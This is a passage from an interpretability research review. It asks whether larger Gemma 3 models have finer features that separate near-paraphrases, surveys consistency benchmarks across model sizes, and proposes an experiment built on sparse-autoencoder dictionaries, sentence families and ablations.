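Frank and Afli (2025), in *PTEB*, asked all five Gemma 3 models to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. They scored each model by the rank correlation between its ratings and human ratings, multiplied by 100 and averaged over nine datasets.

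Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tested four of the sizes on 7,731 facts, each in five wordings. For each wording, they compared the probabilities the model gave statements such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran". If four of the five wordings led to the same answer, they counted the model's confidence in that answer as 0.8. The Brier score is the average squared difference between this confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25.

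Translation is a more drastic form of rewording. *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) measured how much a model's accuracy on maths questions depends on the language.

| | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karne's overlap for English paraphrases | 0.629 | 0.546 | 0.498 | 0.513 | 0.477 |
| Agreement with human similarity ratings | 1.9 | 33.3 | 72.7 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
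| Brier score for agreement across five wordings | 0.220 | 0.187 | 0.147 | 0.117 | – |
| Accuracy gap between languages, in points | – | 24.7 | 13.4 | 7.9 | 4.1 |

All three measures of behaviour improve with every increase in size, while the overlap mostly falls. A growing failure to understand paraphrases seems unlikely to produce this pattern.

More than half of the decline in overlap occurs between 270M and 1B, so it matters whether the smallest model's similarity score is reliable. A model that can't follow the instruction to give a rating will score near zero, however well its activation vectors represent the sentences. Kissling and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing probabilities, and also found an improvement from 270M to 1B. Part of that improvement may reflect only better factual knowledge, though, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy.

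The human ratings also cover the whole range from unrelated to equivalent sentences. A model can therefore get a high correlation by correctly ranking pairs that differ clearly in similarity, even if it can't distinguish "seat" from "cram in".

### Similar words and different meanings

Paraphrases usually share more words than unrelated sentences do, so a model can often recognise them without understanding much. *PAWS* (2019) introduced a dataset without this clue. Many of its sentence pairs contain nearly the same words but differ in meaning, as "The pilot thanked the nurse" and "The nurse thanked the pilot" do. The language model BERT did well on these pairs after training on similar ones.

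Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024), in *PARAPHRASUS*, found that training on PAWS doesn't carry over well to other pairs. They compared a small model trained this way with Llama 3 8B, which had no special training. They asked Llama whether two sentences were "paraphrases" and, separately, whether they were "semantically equivalent". The table gives the percentage of wrong verdicts.

| Sentence pairs | Trained on PAWS | Llama, "paraphrases" | Llama, "semantically equivalent" |
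|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X, a multilingual version of PAWS | 15 | 45 | 41 |
| Related sentences with different meanings (SICK) | 37 | 1 | 0 |
| Simple, certain paraphrases | 31 | 9 | 35 |
| Very similar sentences, some of them paraphrases | 54 | 56 | 38 |

On PAWS-X, where 44% of pairs are paraphrases, Llama's first result is no better than answering "no" every time. On SICK, Llama is almost perfect, while the trained model calls more than a third of the pairs paraphrases. Changing the question to "semantically equivalent" makes Llama stricter, so it accepts fewer false paraphrases but rejects more real ones. If larger models are stricter or more lenient than smaller ones, a single test could show a trend with size even if they understood the sentences equally well.

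The pairs in the bottom row are the closest to Karne's near-paraphrases. Only 32% of them are paraphrases, so answering "no" every time would beat both models. People also find the task difficult. A semantics expert and a student labelled the 338 pairs independently and disagreed on 56.

A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show which difference a model has noticed. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, proposes asking models to identify the kind of change instead, such as a synonym or a new sentence structure. Even advanced models struggled with this, so a model can recognise a paraphrase without being able to identify how the wording changed.

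### The same question in other words

The most detailed size comparison within one model family covers six Qwen 3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave each model several wordings of the same question. They discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, and used two automatic checks to remove paraphrases that changed the meaning. Human annotators agreed with these checks for 92–98% of the pairs they examined.

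Faghih and colleagues then compared the answer to the original wording with the majority verdict over all wordings. In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the two differed in 17.7% of cases for the smallest model and 4.1% for the largest. But a model that is nearly always right has few opportunities to be inconsistent. If $a$ is the accuracy on the original wording and $m$ the accuracy of the majority, two unrelated sets of answers would differ in a fraction

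$$D_{\text{chance}} = a(1-m) + m(1-a)$$

of cases. With $D$ for the observed mismatch, the agreement beyond chance is $\kappa = 1 - D/D_{\text{chance}}$. This is Cohen's kappa, the statistic that the normalised overlap resembles.

| Qwen 3 on GSM8K | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original wording | 63% | 83% | 91% | 93% | 95% | 94% |
| Mismatch | 17.7% | 11.4% | 5.7% | 4.8% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
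| Mismatch expected by chance | 47.4% | 29.2% | 16.8% | 14.1% | 11.6% | 12.5% |
| Agreement beyond chance, $\kappa$ | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Most of the apparent gain in consistency therefore comes from higher accuracy. The remaining rise is small, from 0.63 for the smallest model to 0.67 for the largest. All six values are somewhat too high because the majority includes the original answer. The rise is still evidence against degraded understanding, which would cause a fall, but it is much weaker evidence than the raw mismatch rates suggest.

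Very weak models can also look consistent. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the 0.6B model answered nothing correctly, yet its mismatch was only 9%, compared with 22% for the 1.7B model. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) suggests that some small models repeat a wrong answer however the question is worded. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones tended to be more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79.

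*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) measured how much a model's accuracy on a question varied across three wordings. For general knowledge, the average standard deviation was 0.22 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.11 in the 70B model and 0.10 in the 405B model. However, Choi had kept only questions on which the 8B model was inconsistent, so that model was bound to do badly. The comparison between the 70B and 405B models is fairer, and it shows only a slight improvement. In maths, the variation rose from 0.04 in a 4B Qwen 3 model to 0.06 in a 30B one.

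### Cases where larger models are less consistent

Other studies also found that larger models did no better, or did worse. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested models that judge other models' output, using different wordings of the same question, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Within a single model family, the number of parameters didn't predict how stable the verdicts were.

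Bellibatlu and colleagues also gave the judge each wording twice, because a model can answer the same prompt differently. Suppose a judge agrees with itself 96% of the time on a repeated prompt and 91% of the time on a reworded one. Rewording then lowers agreement by only five points, and the other four points of disagreement are noise. Subtracting the noise can make a very noisy judge appear insensitive to wording, because its agreement is already so low that rewording can't reduce it much. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore didn't interpret results for judges that agreed with themselves less than 90% of the time. Faghih and colleagues avoided most of this noise by always taking the model's most probable output.

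Results for two Gemma 3 models go against the general trend. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested 48 prompt formats for questions about images. Accuracy ranged from 32.3% to 36.3% in the 4B model and from 41.8% to 47.7% in the 27B model, so the larger model was more sensitive. But these were changes of format rather than rewordings, and the difference in sensitivity is smaller when each range is divided by the model's average accuracy (11% for the 4B model and 13% for the 27B model).

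Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, reworded general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark without restricting the kind of change. Relative to the original accuracy, accuracy rose by 3.8% in the 1B model and 2.5% in the 4B model, and fell by 2.9% in the 12B model. Part of the difference could be because the accuracy of a weak model that often guesses can't fall much.

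Averages like these can also hide larger effects. When Chataigner and colleagues switched questions between active and passive voice, the 12B model's accuracy on abstract algebra fell by nearly 12%. Faulty paraphrases may explain the drop, even though changing the voice normally preserves meaning. In a test on other sentences, human annotators rejected more than half of the voice changes that the automatic filter had accepted.

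The choice of measure can also make a larger model look less consistent. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) reports that rewording caused a larger KL divergence between answer probabilities in some larger models, including a 7B Qwen model. Yet the same Qwen model was by far the most consistent in how it ranked the possible answers. The two measures can easily disagree. With two possible answers, a drop in the preferred answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a divergence of about 0.26 bits but leaves the answer unchanged, while a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 gives only 0.001 bits and changes the answer. A confident model can therefore be clearly sensitive to a difference in wording and still give the same answer.

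A model that is more consistent on average can still be unreliable for some wordings. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a model to find paraphrases that cause factual errors. Stronger models generally made fewer errors on a single paraphrase but still often failed on the worst of several.

### Small changes of meaning

Finer features of meaning should help a larger model respond consistently to paraphrases, but also respond differently when a small change of wording alters the meaning. The best evidence for this second effect in Gemma 3 comes from another experiment by Kissling and colleagues, who inserted "possibly" or "certainly" into statements of fact, or began them with a phrase such as "I'm 25% confident that". Smaller models mostly did not respond to these phrases, while larger ones began to adjust their confidence to match them.

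This supports the finer-meaning explanation more directly than any of the consistency results, because "possibly died" and "certainly died" differ by only one word but make different claims. However, the experiment tests whether a model uses the difference, and the model may have represented it all along. Expressions of doubt are common, so the result may not extend to distinctions as subtle as the one between "seat" and "cram in".

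*FLUKE* (2025) suggests that scale has limits. It applied twelve kinds of change to maths problems and measured how badly each disrupted the answers of three Llama 3.1 models.

| Change | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Style | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Active or passive voice | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| Replaced concepts | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Negation | 22 | 17 | 18 |

*FLUKE* concludes that size mainly helps with superficial changes and that deeper changes of meaning remain difficult. But only negation fits this description. Replacing concepts also changes the meaning, and larger models improved about as much on that as on changes of style.

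### Why behaviour can't reveal the features

A model can represent two wordings differently and still respond the same way to both. Suppose the activation vectors for "Their buses seat 40 students each" and "Their buses cram in 40 students each" are $(40, 0)$ and $(40, 5)$, where the first number represents capacity and the second overcrowding. If someone asks how many students fit on a bus, only the first number matters, and the model answers "40" both times. A model without an overcrowding feature would represent both sentences as $(40, 0)$ and also answer "40" both times. The two models would differ only on a question that depends on the second number, such as whether the writer approves of the seating.

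Open-ended requests have the same limitation. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended prompts and measured the similarity of the responses with a separate embedding model. Responses from two different models to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Even responses to paraphrases of one prompt sometimes shared phrases word for word.

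A high similarity score does not show that two responses express the same idea. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that two responses to the same prompt score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, compared with about 0.11 for responses to unrelated prompts. A score of about 0.7 between responses to two wordings of a request may therefore show only that both wordings ask for the same kind of text.

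Schaeffer and colleagues also show that two wordings of one request can produce similar output. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor "about" time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. Jiang and colleagues had asked 43 other models for a metaphor "involving" time, and 90.2% of those responses made the same comparison. A model could represent the two prompts quite differently and still write about a river.

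Embedding models come closer to a direct test, because they output a vector for the text. Frank and Afli reworded the sentences in their similarity datasets and tested three Qwen3 embedding models on the new versions. The smallest model, at 0.6B, lost the least, with its score falling by 4.2 points, compared with 5.5 for the 4B model and 5.0 for the 8B model.

Either degraded understanding or finer features could produce the larger drops. Gemma 3 27B rated the paraphrases only 4.23 out of 5 on average for similarity to the originals, so some of them probably changed the meaning slightly. Frank and Afli still scored the models against human ratings of the *original* sentences, so a model that correctly detected the changes would lose points. The larger models also remained ahead on the reworded sentences, with 78.7 and 79.9 points against 77.2.

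A model that handles a reworded sentence correctly may still give the two versions similar vectors. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) replaced a word in a sentence with its antonym or added a negation, then measured the angle between the sentence's vectors before and after the change. None of the models they tested, including Llama 3 8B, showed the large change they had expected. Vectors from SimCSE, a much smaller model trained to compare sentences, often measured sentence similarity better than vectors from the large language models. A large model may keep the difference in meaning in a few directions that barely affect the overall angle.

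These test results therefore make it very unlikely that degraded understanding is the main cause of Karne's result, but they are much weaker evidence about the other explanations. A larger model could do better on all these tests by making better use of the same features a smaller model has.

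## An experiment that could decide

Nobody has yet tested whether larger models have finer features that separate near-paraphrases. The study proposed below would test this using the five Gemma 3 models, the dictionaries Google has released for them, and about 2,100 sentences. Most of its parts come from published work, but no one has combined them.

Karne compared paraphrases only with unrelated sentences. The proposed experiment adds sentences that differ slightly in meaning and varies the dictionary settings that Karne held fixed in March.

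### The sentences

A shared word can make two sentences look more alike inside a model than a shared meaning does. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) compared pairs of sentences that used the same word with different meanings, such as "bank" for a lender and for a riverside, with pairs that used two synonyms. In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the neurons' activity was more similar for the same-word pairs. In Llama 2 70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same-word pairs and 0.076 for the synonym pairs.

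Comparing rewordings with changes of meaning will therefore mostly measure vocabulary unless both kinds of edit replace the same number of words. The proposed study matches that number within families of seven sentences. Here is one family, built around "The new law may raise rents in the city."

| Compared with the original | Sentence | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The new law might raise rents in the city. | 1 |
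| Small change of meaning | The new law will raise rents in the city. | 1 |
| Large change of meaning | The new law cannot raise rents in the city. | 1 |
| Full rewording | Rents in the city might go up because of the new law. | Several |
| Full rewording with a small change of meaning | Rents in the city will go up because of the new law. | Several |
| Unrelated | The old ferry still leaves from the north pier. | Nearly all |

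The three one-word edits are in the same place and are followed by the same words. At "city" and at the full stop, any difference between the activation vectors must therefore come from the edited word. The replacement words should be about equally common and split into the same number of tokens, because a rare word may change the vector more than a common one.

Even with these precautions, "will" could differ from "might" in ways unrelated to this sentence's meaning. About 100 of the families should therefore make the same word swap in two contexts. Replacing "big" with "large" hardly alters "They bought a big house", but it changes the meaning of "She called her big brother". If the swap separates the second pair of sentences more than the first, the difference can't come from the two words alone.

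The 300 English sentences from Karne's follow-up study are a useful starting point, because each already has a checked paraphrase and an unrelated partner of nearly the same length. The paraphrasing instructions ruled out changes such as "may" to "will" or "some" to "most", which are good examples of small changes in meaning. The instructions to the human validators include larger ones, such as flipped negations, reversed comparisons, and swapped subjects and objects.

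Swapping a sentence's subject and object keeps every word but changes the meaning a lot. The study should include 100 such pairs to check whether the measurement is sensitive enough at each layer and token position.

People then need to grade the differences, since Karne's validators answered only yes or no. Five people would rate each pair from 0 to 5 on how much the sentences differ in what they convey, including the writer's attitude, and separately on how much they differ in style. Karne paid $125 to $200 for each batch of 200 pairs, with two judgments per pair. At that rate, grading the 1,500 related pairs in 300 families would cost between $4,700 and $7,500.

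### Why 30 pairs are too few

Suppose the Jaccard overlap has a standard deviation of 0.12 from one pair to the next. The standard error of an average over 30 pairs is then

$$\frac{0.12}{\sqrt{30}} \approx 0.022$$

The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error, or 0.043. In Karne's data, the overlap for English paraphrases falls by only 0.021 between the 4B and 27B models.

Using the same pairs in both models makes a change in overlap easier to detect. If the overlaps in the two models have a correlation of 0.5, the change in overlap also has a standard deviation of 0.12 across pairs. The average change must be at least 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level.

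| Number of pairs | Standard error | Smallest change the study would probably detect |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.022 | 0.061 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| 300 | 0.007 | 0.019 |
| 600 | 0.005 | 0.014 |

With 30 pairs, the study could detect the drop of 0.083 between 270M and 1B but would usually miss the smaller drop between 4B and 27B. With 300, it would probably detect both. The spread of 0.12 is an assumption, so a pilot with 50 families should measure it before anyone writes the rest.

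The usual margin of error relies on the central limit theorem, which assumes many independent measurements. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this method for language-model benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. It also found that bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, perform poorly on benchmarks this small, and it recommends alternatives such as Bayesian intervals. Sentences in the same family aren't independent, so the analysis should treat the 300 families, not the 1,800 pairs, as the sample.

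### The released dictionaries

Google's dictionaries cover enough widths and L0 values to test whether the decline depends on the single width and L0 that Karne chose. McDougall and colleagues trained the following grid of dictionaries for each of the five models.

| Setting | Available values |
|---|---|
| Dictionary width | About 16,000, 65,000, 262,000 and 1 million latents |
| L0 target | 10, 50 and 150 |
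| Depth in the model | About 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% |
| Random seeds | Extra seeds at only one combination of width and L0 |

That makes 240 dictionaries, not counting the extra seeds. A dictionary's L0 after training doesn't always match its target, so the analysis should use the actual value, which McDougall and colleagues give in a configuration file with each dictionary.

The experiment has to vary dictionary width and L0 separately. Huang and colleagues did this for GPT-2 with three widths, three values of $k$ and three seeds for each combination. As $k$ rose from 32 to 64 to 128, the share of texts where the last selected latent ranked barely above the next one rose from 10% to 27% to 54%. Width had almost no effect on this share. If they had only compared narrow dictionaries at a low $k$ with wide ones at a high $k$, they could easily have attributed the increase to width.

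Equal width also means something different in each model, because larger models have longer activation vectors.

| | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in an activation vector | 640 | 1,152 | 2,560 | 3,840 | 5,376 |
| Latents per entry at an equal width of 65,536 | 102 | 57 | 26 | 17 | 12 |
| Closest available width to 26 latents per entry | 16,384 | 16,384 | 65,536 | 65,536 | 262,144 |
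| Latents per entry at that width | 26 | 14 | 26 | 17 | 49 |

The match is exact for 270M and 4B and within a factor of two for the others. Neither comparison is obviously right. Equal widths give every model the same number of latents, while scaled widths account for how much a larger model has to represent. A trend that appears in both comparisons is much more convincing than a trend in one. In the scaled comparison, the 270M and 4B pair deserves the most weight, because the 27B model's wider dictionary could by itself produce finer latents.

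With this many settings, some would show a trend by chance. Before looking at any results, the researchers should name one main analysis, such as one that uses 65,536 latents, an L0 target of 50, and the last content word, and averages over the four depths. They should also report the results for all the other settings, whether or not those results agree with the main analysis.

### Measurements without a learned dictionary

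A finer distinction in the model should be visible in its activation vectors without an SAE. A simple measure is the *ordering rate*, the share of families in which the small change of meaning moves the vector further than the one-word rewording does. If the vectors carried no information about this difference, the rate would be 50% in every model, however long its vectors are. With 300 families, the rate's standard error is at most 0.029.

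After removing any direction that dominates the vectors, the experiment should measure distance as Wu and Khosla did, using the correlation distance (one minus the correlation between two vectors). But it should compare vectors at single tokens, because Wu and Khosla's averages over whole sentences barely changed when the subject and object were swapped.

A further control uses partly random dictionaries. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs in which some directions or activation patterns stayed at or near their random starting values. These SAEs did about as well as ordinary ones on common tests. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a language model could explain the latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model.

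Researchers would train an ordinary SAE and one with a frozen random decoder on each Gemma 3 model. If paraphrase overlap falls equally in both as model size increases, the learned directions aren't needed to produce the decline. The activation vectors of paraphrases may still have moved apart, but the decline would no longer be evidence for particular features.

### A family of models with the same training data

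Google trained the 1B Gemma 3 model on about 2 trillion tokens and the 27B model on about 14 trillion, so a difference in their features could come from the additional text rather than from model size. The Pythia models avoid this problem because they were all trained on the same data in the same order.

Pythia has no matching set of dictionaries, so researchers would have to train them. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours on one A100, a common data-centre chip, to train one such dictionary, an SAE with 73,728 latents, on Gemma 2 2B. At that rate, covering five Pythia sizes, four depths and three seeds would take 60 dictionaries and about 720 hours. The largest models would take somewhat longer. With three seeds for every model, researchers could also measure how much of any trend is due to the dictionaries. The released Gemma grid allows that check at only one setting.

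### Test 1: does separation follow meaning or wording?

If $s$ and $g$ are again the fractions of latents that a sentence shares with its partner and with an unrelated sentence, the separation of the pair is

$$D = \frac{1 - s}{1 - g}$$

It is 0 when both sentences activate the same latents and 1 when they differ as much as unrelated sentences do. The main result of Test 1 is the gap between two separations:

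$$G = D_{\text{small change}} - D_{\text{rewording}}$$

The invented figures below show how this distinguishes three explanations of a falling overlap.

| | Shared with unrelated sentence | Shared with rewording | Shared with small change | $D$, rewording | $D$, small change | Gap $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Larger model, finer meaning | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
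| Larger model, finer wording | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Larger model, only fewer common latents | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The fraction shared with the rewording is lower in all three versions of the larger model. Only finer distinctions in meaning widen the gap between the two separations. Finer distinctions in wording increase both separations equally, and losing common latents changes neither.

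The human grades allow a more detailed analysis that doesn't depend on calling one edit a rewording and another a change of meaning. For each model $m$, fit

$$D = a_m + b_m \times \text{meaning grade} + c_m \times \text{style grade} + e_m \times \text{words replaced}$$

If $b_m$ rises with model size, larger models separate sentences more for each additional point of difference in meaning. If $c_m$ or $e_m$ rises instead, larger models are more sensitive to wording. Both kinds of sensitivity may well increase, and this analysis can show by how much.

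The full rewordings are a harder test. In the example, the full rewordings with "might" and "will" share the same number of words with the original. A latent that represents certainty should separate the original only from the sentence with "will", while one that merely detects the original word order would separate it from both.

Automatically generated labels are not reliable enough to decide which latents concern meaning. Karne examined 60 cases in which a latent had failed to activate on a Serbian sentence. The label at least partly described the latent's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the sentence at least partly contained the labelled concept in only 58%. Classifying a latent by the sentences that activate it is safer.

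The same data can test the theoretical prediction that models separate wordings when different text follows them. A stronger outside language model would estimate how much the likely continuations of each pair differ, so that every Gemma model is compared against the same estimates. The theory would be supported if larger models separate pairs with different continuations more, and pairs with nearly identical continuations less.

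### Test 2: do narrow latents divide up a broad one?

Karne suggested that larger models distinguish things "which smaller models conflate". Test 2 therefore looks for cases where one broad latent in a small model's dictionary is split into several narrower latents in a large model's dictionary. All the Gemma 3 models tokenize text the same way, so researchers can run two of them on the same text and compare which tokens activate each latent.

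Let $B$ be the set of tokens that activate a broad latent in the small model, and let $N_1, \dots, N_r$ be the sets for $r$ latents in the large model. The precision of a narrow latent is the share of its tokens that also activate the broad one. Joint recall is the share of the broad latent's tokens that activate at least one of the narrow latents:

$$\text{precision}_i = \frac{|N_i \cap B|}{|N_i|}, \qquad \text{joint recall} = \frac{|B \cap (N_1 \cup \dots \cup N_r)|}{|B|}$$

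Suppose a latent in the small model responds to how many people something holds and is active on 100 tokens. The large model has three latents for more specific cases.

| Latent in the large model | Active tokens | Tokens shared with the broad latent | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary seating | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| Overcrowding | 35 | 33 | 94% |
| Spare room | 30 | 28 | 93% |

The three latents' overlaps with the broad latent add up to 99 tokens, but four tokens activate two of the latents, so together the three cover 95 of the broad latent's 100 tokens, a joint recall of 95%. Matching latents one to one would miss this joint coverage, since the best single match has a Jaccard overlap of only $38/102 \approx 0.37$ with the broad latent.

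High precision and recall can also arise by chance. Suppose the text has 10,000 tokens and the large model's dictionary has 20,000 latents, each active on a single random token. The broad latent is active on 1% of the tokens, so about 200 of those latents will be active on one of its tokens. Each of these 200 has a precision of 100%, and together they cover about 87% of the broad latent's tokens.

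| | Real division | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Number of narrow latents | 3 | 200 |
| Precision on the text used to choose them | 93–95% | 100% |
| Joint recall on that text | 95% | 87% |
| Precision on new text | About the same | About 1% |

The remedy is to choose the narrow latents on one half of a much longer text and calculate precision and recall on the other half. Peng and colleagues used held-out texts this way when looking for latents that matched known categories. A reasonable rule would allow at most five narrow latents, each active on at least 50 tokens in the first half. It would require at least 90% precision and 80% joint recall in the second half. No single narrow latent should cover more than half of the broad latent's tokens, since it would then be closer to a replacement for the broad latent than a part of it.

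A clean division still doesn't prove that the large model's features are finer. Peng and colleagues describe a latent in a 4,096-latent dictionary that responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. A dictionary with 131,072 latents, trained on the same embedding model, had separate latents for these. The smaller dictionary had mixed unrelated features that the model kept apart. A similar mixture in the dictionary for a small Gemma model would pass the test even though the small model kept the features apart.

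Two baselines can help show whether the large model's dictionary is finer. The first compares dictionaries trained on the same model with different random seeds, which shows how many latents divide when neither dictionary is finer. The second reverses the original comparison and looks for broad latents in the large model that divide into narrower ones in the small model. If 18% of the small model's latents divide in the large model and only 6% of the large model's latents divide in the small one, the large model's dictionary is finer in a way that random differences can't explain. If both figures are 12%, there is no sign of a difference in granularity.

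At equal width, the small model has far more latents per vector dimension, which should if anything lead it to divide features more finely than the large model. Clearly more divisions in the large model would therefore be strong evidence for the claim.

*MetaSAEs* proposes a way to distinguish a real split from a latent that has only become more specialised. After a real split, the original latent should often be active together with several different new latents. The paper's measure of joint activity corrects for how often each latent is active, because two common latents will often be active together by chance.

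Absorption can make a real division look like a failure. Chanin and colleagues show that an SAE can reconstruct a vector perfectly even when a specific latent takes over only part of a general one's work. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for a general and a specific feature, both present with strength 1. If the specific latent takes over a fraction $\delta$ of the general feature, the general latent has the value $1 - \delta$, and

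$$(1 - \delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

With $\delta = 0.4$, the general latent falls to 0.6. If its threshold is 0.7, it disappears from the count, though the model represents the general feature as strongly as before. When this happens in the small model's dictionary, the large model's narrow latents seem to be active on tokens without the general feature, and their precision falls. A simple classifier for the general feature, trained on the small model's activation vectors, would recover the missing tokens.

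The large model may also keep its broad latent alongside the narrow ones. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of broader and narrower latents in their largest Gemini dictionary, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. The analysis should record whether the large model keeps the broad latent, because paraphrases lose less overlap if it does.

The divisions most relevant to Karne's claim are those that separate near-paraphrases, because a large model could divide thousands of latents for food without gaining any that distinguish "may" from "will". For each pair of sentences, researchers would count the large model's latents that separate the two sentences and belong to a divided latent of the small model. They would also check whether the small model's latent is active on both sentences.

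### Test 3: do the separating latents matter?

Karne named ablation as future work. In the proposed version, people write two follow-ups for each pair of sentences, one that fits only the first sentence and one that fits only the second. For example, "Economists disagree about whether it will" fits "The new law may raise rents in the city", while "The only question is by how much" fits "The new law will raise rents in the city". Even the smallest model can assign probabilities to these follow-ups without needing to follow instructions.

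For each sentence, subtract the log-probability of the first follow-up from that of the second. Let $\Delta_0$ be the difference between the two sentences on this measure, and $\Delta_1$ the difference after ablating the separating latents. The share of the distinction that the ablation removes is

$$E = 1 - \frac{\Delta_1}{\Delta_0}$$

If ablating the separating latents reduces the difference from 2.0 to 0.8, $E$ is 60%. If ablating random latents reduces it only to 1.9, $E$ is 5%. Together, these results would be evidence that the separating latents carry much of the distinction. A second set of follow-ups that differ in tone but have similar content would show whether the latents affect style instead.

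The ablation should remove each latent's whole direction from both sentences, at every token from the edited word onwards. Removing it only at the full stop would leave the information available at earlier tokens. Researchers should also use KL divergence to measure the overall change in next-token probabilities, in case the follow-ups miss an important effect.

The random latents must match the separating ones in number, activation strength and frequency. Separating latents often activate weakly, so comparing them with strongly activating random latents would make them look unimportant. Matching how much each ablation removes from the activation vector is even better, especially when comparing models of different sizes.

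Ait Hou and Hwa ablated neurons that responded to one meaning of a word but not another and, for comparison, equally many random neurons. In models of up to 345 million parameters, ablating the selective neurons changed the output three to five times as much as ablating the comparison groups. At 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1. This could mean that larger models spread a meaning over more neurons, or just that a group of about 50 neurons is a smaller part of a larger model.

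The random group is also noisier than one might expect. Ait Hou and Hwa report these changes in GPT-2's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text.

| Ablated neurons | Change for the first meaning | Change for the second meaning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective for the first meaning | +0.55 | −0.10 | 0.66 |
| Selective for the second meaning | +0.10 | +2.62 | 2.52 |
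| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 | 0.32 |

Removing a random group of neurons *improved* the predictions for both meanings, but by unequal amounts. Removing the neurons selective for the first meaning produced a difference between the two meanings only about twice as large. A single random group is therefore not enough for comparison. The proposed study should draw at least 100 random groups for each set of separating latents and check where the set's effect falls among theirs.

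Latents close to their thresholds need to be analyzed separately, because a rewording turns them off most easily. If leaving out latents within 10% of their thresholds changes the results of all three tests a lot, instability probably explains the original results.

### Objections

The most serious objection is that latents may not be the model's own units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* argues that dictionaries are incomplete and that some of their latents can be divided further. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all among the most common. Google's dictionaries for Gemma 3 combine these two methods.

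The proposed study looks for rare, narrow features, which dictionaries could miss in every model. Finding no divisions in Test 2 would therefore be weak evidence against finer features. This objection applies less to a positive result if the activation vectors show the same trend and the random dictionaries don't. Even then, the result would show that larger models make finer distinctions, but not that each distinction corresponds to one feature.

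Decomposing a model's parameters, rather than its activation vectors, may eventually help. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divide the parameters into simple parts. They look for parts that can explain the model's output on any input even when most of the other parts are missing. This produced less splitting than two activation-based methods, but their model had only 67 million parameters and four layers. The method would have to work on much larger models before it could replace SAEs here.

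Another objection is that human grades are the wrong standard. People may consider "might" and "may" equivalent while a model has good reason to separate them, perhaps because they appear in different kinds of text. Separating them would count as finer wording in Test 1, even if the model is detecting a real difference in meaning that the raters missed. Comparing the likely continuations would help find such pairs.

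### What each result would mean

The table assumes that the main analysis and most of the other dictionary settings agree, except where it says otherwise.

| Pattern of results as models grow | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Small changes of meaning separate sentences increasingly more than rewordings do, also in the activation vectors. The large model divides latents that the small model activates on both sentences. Ablating separating latents removes much of the preference between follow-ups that differ in content. | Finer meaning |
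| Rewordings and small changes of meaning both separate sentences more, but the gap stays the same. Separation follows the style grades, and ablation mainly affects tone. | Finer wording |
| The gap grows, and separation also follows the style grades more closely. | Finer meaning and finer wording together |
| Small and large changes of meaning become harder to tell from rewordings. Ablation makes predictions worse after one wording only. | Degraded understanding |
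| Overlaps fall, but the separation $D$ stays the same for every kind of edit. | Fewer common latents |
| The decline disappears with a different width, L0 or seed, or without latents near their thresholds. The ordering rate doesn't change. | An SAE effect |
| The decline appears at the full stop but not at the last content word, or only with Karne's 30 triplets. | Position and sample |
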